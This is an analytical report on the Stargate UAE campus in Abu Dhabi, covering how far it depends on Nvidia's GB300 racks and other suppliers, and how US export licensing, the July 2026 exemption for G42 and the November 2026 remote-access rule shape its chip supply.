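The concern about Washington does not depend on who runs Nvidia, and Huang's return may have made it more pressing. On the day of the board's vote, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, published Scissors and Wong's *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), which criticized Washington for "protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Six days later, Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Trump's intervention was fueling calls from both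 parties for tighter export limits. But those calls were about chips for China, and Congress could restrict those sales without reducing what the UAE receives. The danger to the campus comes from measures broad enough to cover both countries.

Huang's return also gave supporters of chip exports their best-known advocate back. By 2 December he was again defending licensed sales to China as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Trump still values his advice, but his advocacy may do the Gulf's cause as much harm as good in Congress, where members of both parties were questioning him that week.

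The hopeful article in The National came out after the reinstatement, so events did not make it outdated in the same way. But with Nvidia more settled, the article's argument depends almost entirely on Trump's tax, which did not yet exist.

### The facts on which the views turn

Much of the disagreement depends on how badly the campus needs Nvidia. If G42 and its partners could fill the buildings with another company's chips, Huang's relationships and Nvidia's legal troubles would matter much less. But changing suppliers would barely reduce the risk from Washington, because the obvious alternatives are American too. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, names AMD alongside Nvidia in its account of US chip policy.

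Soliman's case depends more on who controls approvals than on anything at Nvidia. Hancock quotes the view that Congress has "limited direct power here", since the executive branch issues export licenses. While that remains true, the campus's safety depends mostly on Trump's support. Some members of Congress want more power over exports. Lawfare describes the fight over the AI Overwatch Act, one of several pending chip bills, as partly a dispute between Congress and the president over who controls export policy.

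If Congress does gain more control, much will depend on how lawmakers view the UAE. Members of both parties are angry about chips reaching China, but it is less clear how many regard the UAE as part of that problem. Those who see it as a trusted ally could support strict new rules that exempt the UAE.

All four views assume that the campus most needs chips, or permission to use them. If electricity or the threat of another Iranian attack holds it back more, a slower flow of chips would do less harm than the headlines in November implied. The main constraint may also differ by phase. The first two buildings are finished but may still be empty, so a delay in chips could affect them immediately. The later phases still need buildings and power before they can use any chips.

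## How far the campus depends on Nvidia's chips

How much the campus depends on Nvidia varies a great deal from one phase to the next. The companies behind Stargate UAE chose Nvidia's GB300 for its full gigawatt but left the choice of chips for the rest of the campus more open. Owners can still plan for another supplier before construction starts, but converting a building full of one company's machines is expensive.

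### What Nvidia sells besides GPUs

Nvidia sells the GB300 for large data centers as part of a rack, or cabinet of computers, called the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia's product page lists 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace central processors (CPUs) in each rack. Nvidia designs both the GPUs and the CPUs, which run general software and keep the GPUs supplied with data.

Lenovo, a computer maker that sells its own version of the rack, publishes a detailed parts list. Eighteen flat drawers, known as compute trays, each hold four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays contain switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia also provides the copper cables at the back, which link every GPU to every switch tray so that the 72 GPUs can work almost like one large processor. The rack itself follows an Nvidia standard called MGX, which is unrelated to the Abu Dhabi investment company of the same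 name.

In this version, NVLink ends at the edge of the rack. To join racks into a cluster, Nvidia sells network cards and either Quantum-X800 InfiniBand or Spectrum-X Ethernet networks. Cisco is to provide networking for Stargate UAE, so some of the equipment between the racks may not be Nvidia's. Nvidia's Mission Control software distributes work among the GPUs and connects the computers to the building's systems. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

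Several manufacturers assemble these racks. The Taiwanese company ASRock showed one at a trade fair in 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB300 NVL72 AI server in the flesh at Computex 2025* (2025). A buyer can switch assemblers, but all of them need the same parts from Nvidia.

Lenovo rates the rack at 135 kilowatts (kW), with peaks of up to 155 kW. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat from one cabinet. Liquid flows through metal plates on the processors and carries away about 90% of it, while air cools the storage drives and some of the network parts. On a second page, Lenovo puts the air-cooled share at 18 kW, or about 13%, so Nvidia exaggerates slightly when it describes the rack as "fully liquid-cooled". The buildings in Abu Dhabi therefore need pipes, pumps and coolant units for these racks, as well as some conventional air conditioning.

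### How many GPUs the campus can hold

The number of GPUs a site can run is its power divided by the power each GPU needs, including the GPU's share of the equipment around it. TweakTown gives 1.4 kW for the GPU alone. Dividing the rack's 135 kW among its 72 GPUs gives a higher figure, about 1.9 kW, because the CPUs, switches and fans also use electricity. Networking outside the rack and cooling add to that, so the round figure of 2 kW per GPU is probably a little low.

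At 2 kW per GPU, the first 200 MW would power about 100,000 GPUs in nearly 1,400 racks. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would power about 500,000, and the 5 GW campus 2.5 million. IEEE ComSoc estimates a million top GPUs per gigawatt, twice as many, but that allows only 1 kW for each, which is less than the GB300's GPU uses by itself.

The number of GPUs also depends on what the companies mean by 200 MW. If they mean IT power, 2 kW per GPU leaves a small margin above the rack's own consumption. If the 200 MW also covers cooling through an Abu Dhabi summer, the figure might be nearer 2.5 kW per GPU, and the two buildings would hold about 80,000 GPUs.

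A larger uncertainty is how many GPUs the export license of November 2025 covers. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 received approval to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". "Chip" could mean one GPU, which is the natural reading, or a GB300 module, which carries one CPU and two GPUs. Lenovo's parts list has two of these modules in every compute tray. Nvidia calls the same arrangement in the previous model, the GB200, a "superchip". Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the license as covering tens of thousands of GB300 "servers", which could mean trays or even whole racks.

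| What one "chip" means | GPUs in 35,000 "chips" | Power at 2 kW per GPU | Share of the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 35,000 | 70 MW | 35% |
| One module with two GPUs | 70,000 | 140 MW | 70% |
| One compute tray with four GPUs | 140,000 | 280 MW | 140% |
| One rack with 72 GPUs | 2.52 million | About 5 GW | About 25 times |

Either of the first two readings is possible. The department cannot have meant racks, since 35,000 of them would fill the campus, and trays are unlikely because people don't normally call a tray a chip. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the approval gave G42 the Nvidia chips it needed for the first phase. That fits the two-GPU reading better, although even 70,000 GPUs would probably leave some of the 200 MW unused. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated with the Commerce Department for G42, told Semafor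 that the campus would "require a lot more". Which reading is right has mattered less since July 2026, when Washington temporarily let G42 import unlimited numbers of advanced chips.

Later phases would need chips at a much higher rate. In January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company planned to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter after the first phase (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). At 2 kW per GPU, that means 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs a quarter. The upper end comes to a million a year, twice the annual quota that the press reported in 2025. But Xiao's timetable was optimistic. He expected the first 200 MW to come online within a couple of months, and in December only the buildings were finished.

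### The cost of changing systems

An AMD processor does not fit into a GB300 tray, so an owner who wanted to change suppliers would have to replace whole racks. The building would keep most of its value, because any AI computer needs a grid connection, transformers and a cooling plant. The expensive changes would be inside the halls. Builders size the pipes, coolant units and power connections for particular racks, and another maker's machines may need more cooling in one place and less in another. The network would also need a new layout, and the operators would need new management software.

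The users' programs would then have to run on the new machines. Engineers can adapt an AI model to a different chip, but they have to rewrite the parts tuned for Nvidia and test everything again. OpenAI would also have to agree to the change for any cluster built for it. Meanwhile the buildings would earn nothing, and a rival chipmaker might fill its existing customers' orders first.

The owner can avoid much of this cost by deciding early. NVLink joins GPUs only within a rack, so one hall can hold Nvidia machines and the next can hold another company's. G42 could keep the GB300 in the first two buildings and design a later one for AMD without converting anything. The two suppliers' machines would not form a single tightly connected cluster, which matters for training the largest models but much less for answering users' questions.

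Nvidia's other ties in Abu Dhabi make a change of chips less likely but don't rule it out. In September 2025 the company opened a joint AI and robotics laboratory with the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, as Wendel reported in *UAE partners with Nvidia on AI push*. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. Combs (2026) quoted Xiao in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* as saying, "Frontier open models are essential." Open models are ones that their makers publish for others to download and adapt. If anything, they would give G42 more freedom to change chips, because it could adapt them to new hardware without waiting for their makers.

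### Other American chips

G42 was seeking chip suppliers other than Nvidia more than a year before the crisis. It wanted AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to supply some of the campus's computing capacity, according to a person with direct knowledge of its negotiations cited in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). All three companies are American, so buying from them would be consistent with Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba's statement in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not diversifying away" (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026).

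By January 2026 G42 had also received licenses for Cerebras and AMD chips, according to Xiao, who said the chips for the UAE would be "mostly Nvidia." A license only allows a sale, and what each company has agreed to supply varies widely.

Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, has the closest ties to G42. Chipmakers normally cut a disk of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras makes a single chip from nearly the whole wafer. A G42 affiliate bought 1% of the company for $40 million in 2021. Those ties later delayed Cerebras's stock market listing, and G42 gave up its stake, according to Semafor. G42 remained the company's largest customer. Two UAE organizations accounted for 86% of Cerebras's $510 million revenue in 2025, according to *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke 2026), an analysis of its listing documents, so the company evidently depends on Abu Dhabi far more than the reverse.

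Much of the hardware from this partnership is outside the UAE. G42 and Cerebras are developing a $900 million network of nine supercomputers, and the three that were online by May 2026 are in the United States, according to UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026). G42 has also agreed to deploy a Cerebras supercomputer in India (Ghosh, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, 2026). In Abu Dhabi, Cerebras is aiming for 40 MW, which Semafor put at less than 1% of the campus's planned capacity, and wants to put its machines in the campus. UAE Perspectives also mentions $1.4 billion in long-term purchase agreements but does not say where the machines would go.

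The partnership's most useful contribution so far may be experience in training and running AI models without Nvidia's chips. Jais 2, an Arabic language model from G42's Inception unit and Abu Dhabi's AI university, was trained on Cerebras machines and now runs on them. In August 2025 Cerebras and Core42, G42's cloud business, began offering one of OpenAI's open models on Cerebras hardware. Both announcements came from companies with a commercial interest, but the services exist and show that UAE engineers can move important work away from Nvidia.

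Burke describes a $20 billion agreement for Cerebras to provide OpenAI with 750 MW of capacity for inference, which means running finished models for users. That is almost 19 times what Cerebras plans for Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is the expected user of Stargate UAE, and this agreement should make it more willing to accept non-Nvidia machines in later buildings. Inference is also a large part of what G42 wants to sell from the campus. But the OpenAI contract will take up much of Cerebras's production, which may leave less for G42.

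AMD is the nearest substitute for Nvidia because it also makes GPUs for large data centers. In its statement on the November 2025 approval, G42 (2025) named AMD among the American companies with which it expected to expand its work. The size of any AMD order for the UAE is not public. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, had a much clearer plan. It intended to install up to 500 MW of AMD equipment, worth about $10 billion, and the same amount of Nvidia's, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). This suggests that a Gulf buyer can negotiate with both companies at once, though Humain still has to get the equipment installed and working. G42's statement also mentions Qualcomm, but even less is public about what Qualcomm might supply.

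Chips designed by cloud companies could matter more in the long run. Google and Amazon make AI processors for their own data centers. American companies are supposed to receive most of the campus's capacity, and they may prefer to fill their share with their own designs. The July 2026 rule (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026) lets Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft bring advanced chips into the country without individual licenses, whether or not the chips are Nvidia's. As of September 2025, Google and Microsoft were the furthest along in talks with G42 about becoming tenants, but none of the cloud companies had reached an agreement. By early December 2026, no plan to install their own chips at the campus had become public.

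### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative from outside the United States, but they aren't realistic for now. G42 once had Huawei chips in its AI data centers. According to Phenomenal World, the Biden administration's Commerce Department persuaded G42 in secret negotiations to remove them and sell its holdings in Chinese technology companies. This allowed Microsoft to invest in G42 in 2024.

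Huawei tried to sell AI chips to the UAE while American approvals were slow, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. But in May 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that Huawei could not make enough chips to supply foreign customers, and noted new US guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate export controls. Huawei's production may have grown since then, but G42 could still lose access to AMD, Cerebras and Nvidia chips if it installed Chinese processors at the campus. Huawei would become a serious option only if Washington had already cut off the UAE's supply of American chips.

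### What a change of chief executive could affect

Nvidia's leadership has the least influence over chips already in the country, because a new chief executive could not take them back. The first batch, delivered by May 2026, consisted of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to the South China Morning Post. The owners will still need software updates and spare parts. For next-day repairs, Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2% of the order on site, which would be about 500 compute trays for 100,000 GPUs. With that many spares, a cluster could run for some time even if deliveries of parts stopped, though it would gradually lose capacity as machines failed.

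Undelivered orders are more at risk. In May 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that G42 would order hundreds of thousands of GPUs for 2026, but G42 has not published the number it ordered. When chips are scarce, Nvidia's managers decide whose orders to fill first. A chief executive with no ties to the Gulf might move G42 down the list or insist on more checks before shipping. A contract would limit that freedom, and so would the amount of money involved. In November Nvidia said it still expected to meet its commitments to customers, and there is no public sign that the resignation delayed any delivery to Abu Dhabi. Huang's return removed most of this risk, but investigators or Nvidia's own lawyers might still slow shipments.

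The choice of chief executive could matter most for the remaining 4 GW, because any Nvidia chips installed there will mainly be later products. The next generation, Vera Rubin, was already on the market before the crisis. In August 2026 CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reported that another Abu Dhabi company was installing one of the region's first Vera Rubin systems. A new chief executive would have come too late to change Vera Rubin's design, but could have changed later generations, their prices and how hard Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell them in the Gulf.

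In July 2026 Nvidia and a Japanese consortium announced a 140 MW data center with 27,500 of the newer Rubin GPUs, as James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. That is about 5 kW per GPU. The comparison with the GB300's 2 kW is rough because the 140 MW probably includes cooling and some spare capacity. At the Japanese ratio, 4 GW would power fewer than 800,000 GPUs rather than 2 million, though each would do more work.

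If the new racks use much more power than the GB300, G42 will have to redesign its halls even if it stays with Nvidia, so switching suppliers would add relatively little cost. The later phases are therefore where Nvidia's leadership could affect the campus most and where G42 is freest to choose another supplier. G42 has made little use of that freedom so far. Filling 4 GW without Nvidia would take 100 times the capacity that Cerebras plans for Abu Dhabi.

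## How US export approval works and what the UAE has received

G42 needs US government permission to receive chips from any American chipmaker. Until July 2026, that permission took the form of a license for a fixed number of chips. Since then, the Commerce Department has let G42 and a short list of other UAE buyers import AI chips without a license, but G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027.

### Who applies and who decides

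The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the license. For Abu Dhabi, the exporter could be Nvidia, a manufacturer that assembles Nvidia's racks, or an American cloud company equipping its own data center. The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The application describes the goods, their quantity and their purpose, and names the end users and the "ultimate consignee", the party that will receive the goods abroad.

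Whether a chip needs a license depends on its speed and destination. BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, so they cover both the A100 and the much faster GB300.

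The UAE came under these controls in 2023. US regulations listed it in a group of countries that raised concerns about missile technology, and BIS used that group, among others, to decide which destinations needed a license. The listing had little to do with AI, but it gave Washington control over the UAE's supply of AI chips.

Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application to BIS. BIS has nine days to pass it on, and the other departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, then to assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but time the government spends seeking more information or negotiating assurances from the buyer's country may not count. G42 waited six months after the campus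 was unveiled for its first big approval.

The White House can also take over decisions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In November 2026, BIS published a rule on renting out computing power that was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Because two presidents announced the UAE deal together, the formal procedure is probably a poor guide to who decides.

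### Conditions and checks

A license usually comes with conditions. BIS can limit who may use the chips, require guards and cybersecurity at the site, and demand regular reports. The buyer cannot resell the chips or move them to another country without further permission. The department made G42's November 2025 approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that the compliance systems some UAE companies built for such approvals will shape what Washington asks of others in the region.

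Officials can run an end-use check before they approve a license, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and has a plausible use for the goods, and another after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, according to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register.

Exporters do much of the daily checking. They break the law if they ship goods "knowing" that a violation has occurred or will occur, and Morgan Lewis notes that the legal definition of knowing includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. A company therefore can't plead ignorance if it ignores obvious warning signs.

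In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed fears of smuggling from the Gulf by pointing out that a server rack is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector could just count them. Counting is a good way to check whether racks have been removed, but it doesn't address remote rentals, which were mostly legal until November 2026. BIS had considered selling computing power a service outside its export rules since 2009, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

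### G42's Chinese past and Microsoft's first licenses

American doubts about G42 predate the campus. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies feared the company could pass American technology to China. G42 had worked with several Chinese companies, including Huawei. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party still asked the Commerce Department in January 2024 to consider restricting exports to G42.

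The department never did so. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and Chinese holdings, which cleared the way for Microsoft's investment in April 2024. The two companies gave both governments binding security assurances. Supporters of G42 can fairly say that it gave up a real business relationship to win American trust. Its critics worry more about knowledge and personal contacts, which a company cannot sell off like equipment or holdings.

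Microsoft was the first to benefit. It used the GPUs it imported under Biden-era licenses to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft said these GPUs were equivalent to 21,500 A100s. Some were newer chips that each count as several A100s, so the usual figure of more than 21,000 GPUs overstates the number of chips.

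Under these licenses, an American company held the chips in the UAE and was accountable to the US government for them. The campus later followed the same pattern.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a license to export the most powerful chips to almost any country and sorted countries into tiers. The UAE was in the middle tier, where each country could import about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, not counting those imported through special programs for trusted companies. Under that cap, a 5 GW campus would have been possible only if American cloud companies owned nearly all the chips.

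Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the campus on 15 May.

The cap no longer applied, but the UAE still needed licenses because the 2023 controls remained in force. The administration first promised to replace the rule behind the cap, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that it no longer planned to. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026. In the meantime, countries had to negotiate with Washington one by one, which suited the UAE as a rich ally with something to offer.

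### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

Neither government announced the agreement's best-known term, an annual quota for chip imports. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with a draft, that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the country. The quota was a ceiling that the two sides had discussed, and exporters still had to apply for licenses before shipping any chips.

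In return, the UAE made financial promises and agreed to prevent diversion and bring its rules on sensitive technology closer to American ones. It also promised to cut AI ties with China, but it's unclear how far that promise extends beyond G42, since Alibaba was still expanding in the UAE in September 2026.

The UAE made two separate pledges to invest in the United States. The larger one, made in March 2025 before the campus existed, was for $1.4 trillion over ten years. The May agreement added a narrower promise to build or pay for American data centers at least as large and as powerful as the ones the UAE got at home.

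The smaller pledge matters more for the chips, because Washington can check it against particular projects. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules in July 2026, it noted in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments, but gave no figure for what the UAE had spent. The July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That figure can't measure progress since May 2025, because the UAE would have had to invest nearly two years' economic output in 14 months.

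### The delay of 2025

The chips did not arrive after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the deal was on hold because some US officials feared the chips would end up in China. These officials were especially uneasy about selling directly to G42. Sacks and others in the administration thought the greater risk was that a refusal would push the Gulf toward Huawei.

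Exports were also delayed because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its investments in the United States before the chips shipped. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE after the country made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The approvals were for American companies' projects and did not include G42.

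Microsoft, one of the companies that won approval, announced on 3 November that it had received further licenses in September, under "stringent" safeguards, as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the UAE. The Associated Press reported that the licenses covered more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including GB300s, but Microsoft was again counting A100 equivalents, 60,400 in all. If all the new chips were GB300s, there would be roughly 5,000 to 7,500 GPUs, depending on which of the chip's speeds the calculation uses.

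The night before Microsoft's announcement, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said of Nvidia's most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States." His Commerce Department had licensed some for Abu Dhabi two months earlier. The president's remarks, including his later threat to tax data centers abroad, may therefore be a poor guide to US policy on the campus.

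On 19 November 2025, the department authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s and gave Humain, in Saudi Arabia, permission for the same number. G42's negotiator, Talal Al Kaissi, had flown nearly a million miles between Abu Dhabi and Washington to secure the deal, according to Semafor. The license covered about a third of what G42 would have received in a single year under the reported quota, if both count chips the same way. It still marked a change in policy, because Washington was now willing to let an Emirati company, and not only American companies operating in the UAE, receive the best chips in bulk.

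The first batch arrived in May 2026, after nearly six months. Its size is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the license G42 had used when the rules changed again two months later.

### The relaxation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concern and into one reserved for close partners. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. The official text also makes this connection, crediting the UAE with "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February.

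The new status makes it easier to export most sensitive goods, such as drones, satellites and oil equipment, to approved buyers. The UAE's new group would normally have freed it from the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS deliberately kept the requirement and exempted only the buyers it named. The exemption covers both the fastest class of AI chips, which includes the GB300, and a slower class, along with the servers that contain them.

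The named buyers are:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

An exporter can ship without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on this list. Khazna, which is building the campus, is not named on it. That may not matter while Khazna only provides the buildings and others own the chips, but it could if Khazna wanted to buy computers itself.

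Other companies can ask to join. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy can object to an ordinary license, but the rule gives them no role in this decision. New buyers could therefore get approval faster and with fewer people able to object.

Exporters must still apply to send chips and servers to MGX, but BIS intends to "favorably review" their applications. BIS states this intention in one sentence of the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself. That sentence drew more criticism than anything else in the document. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, noted that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company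 affiliated with Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. The payment gives a future administration an obvious reason to review the rule, though it does not prove that anyone did MGX a favor.

Even under the license exemption, exporters need a license to supply any company headquartered in China, including its offices in Abu Dhabi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. Exporters may also need a license if they know that the chips will be used to train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

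### The November rule on renting out computing power

Four months later, BIS closed much of the gap that inspectors could not see. Its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several sites.

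A TPP of twelve million equals about 2,400 A100s, or 200 GB300 GPUs at their top speed, which gives each a TPP of about 60,000. Those 200 GPUs would fill fewer than three of the nearly 1,400 racks that the first 200 MW of the campus could hold. G42 could therefore rent only a tiny part of that capacity to Chinese companies before it needed a license.

G42's place on the July list would not exempt it from the new rule, because BIS put the rule in the part of the regulations on forbidden uses and users, which the July exemption does not override. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

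The rule also introduced a new license requirement for five countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The UAE is not among them. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens any country that tolerates evasion with new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, among other consequences. The UAE had gained a higher status in July.

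### What is licensed, shipped and promised

These approvals are of different kinds, although reports on the campus often add them together. A quota in a draft agreement is a promise, a license permits a sale that may never happen, and the July exemption permits sales without setting a quantity.

| Date | What Washington gave | Status | Chips known to have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Licenses for Microsoft | Licensed and shipped | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
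| May 2025 | Reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Promised | None under the quota itself |
| September 2025 | Licenses for Microsoft, equivalent to 60,400 A100s | Licensed | No public count |
| November 2025 | License for G42, up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, partly shipped | First batch by May 2026, size not public |
| July 2026 | No license needed for named buyers | Permitted without a limit, for G42 until 6 April 2027 | No public count |

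The only quantity of chips known to be in the UAE is therefore the oldest and smallest, and those chips belong to Microsoft. The public record shows that the US has approved exports of the GB300s that Stargate UAE needs and that at least one delivery has been made, but it gives no total.

### How Washington could take approvals back

The existing deals have little legal protection, and Mohammed Soliman's argument that they are safe is about politics. The Export Administration Regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. A company that lost its license would have few grounds to sue, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law on how agencies must act. Nvidia would probably not owe G42 damages either, since contracts for controlled goods normally excuse the seller if the government forbids the sale.

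BIS did not have to invite public comment before it issued the July exemption, which took effect on the 10th, four days before its official publication. It could withdraw the exemption, or remove G42 from the list, just as quickly. It could also put G42 on the Entity List, the trade blacklist to which it added Megaspeed in November, though that would be an extraordinary step against a company run by the UAE's national security adviser.

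Washington has used these powers before. In May 2024 it revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. Huawei was a blacklisted Chinese company, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would treat an ally. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers with factories in China, are a closer parallel. They had standing permission to bring in American equipment without individual licenses, much as G42 now has for chips. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this permission in 120 days. It then replaced the permission with approvals that the companies must renew every year, and production continued. A similar change is a more plausible danger for G42 than a sudden ban.

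Chips that have already arrived are much safer, because revoking a license does not bring them back and G42 could go on using them. They remain subject to US rules, however, so G42 would need permission to sell or move them, and a blacklisting would cut off spare parts and software updates from Nvidia. The November rule also covers chips already abroad when an owner changes how a data center uses them, even if that owner had no part in the original export.

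Under the July rule, G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's introduction is less strict than the regulation itself, requiring G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule never defines the phrase. Registering a parent company in Delaware would be simple, but if the phrase means American ownership, Sheikh Tahnoun would have to give up control of the company leading the country's largest AI project.

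G42 plans to finish the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE in late 2028, long after that date, so most of the cluster's chips will probably arrive once it has passed. If G42 has no new approval by then, exporters will have to apply for licenses again to ship to it. The American companies' exemptions have no end date, so Oracle or OpenAI could import and own the chips, with G42 as landlord. That would keep the campus growing, but G42 would lose the direct access to chips that it spent most of 2025 negotiating for.

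## Whether the scandal will make Washington stricter

The scandal has made it easier for Congress to tighten controls on AI chips, but as of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the Commerce Department was known to have taken a step aimed at the UAE. The greater danger for the campus is that rules meant to stop China would also apply to every other foreign buyer.

### How a case in Singapore could affect Abu Dhabi

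The suspicions about Megaspeed concern chips in Southeast Asia and customers in China. They could affect Abu Dhabi if lawmakers conclude that any foreign buyer might do what Megaspeed is suspected of doing. Those lawmakers will want controls that apply to a chip wherever it goes, which would cover G42 too.

That conclusion overlooks how differently Washington controlled the two companies' purchases. Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no license to send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia, unless the buyer was based in China or another embargoed country. Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a partner, but US officials did not have to approve Megaspeed's purchases in advance. G42 waited six months for its first big license and accepted security and reporting conditions. The Megaspeed case is better evidence about lightly controlled trade than about buyers that Washington has vetted.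 The difference has narrowed since July, when G42 stopped needing a license for each purchase.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the November rule on renting out computing power more than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Alice Huang affair. But the law firm Wiley described it as "long-awaited", and it also covers chip design and manufacturing, which have nothing to do with Huang. It came out less than three weeks after the first report about Huang, which is very little time to write something so technical.

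The rule's new license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries exempts companies with American headquarters. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restores an older requirement for several groups of countries, including one called D:4. The UAE had been in D:4 but was due to leave it under the July changes, according to *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. This part of the rule should therefore not affect the UAE.

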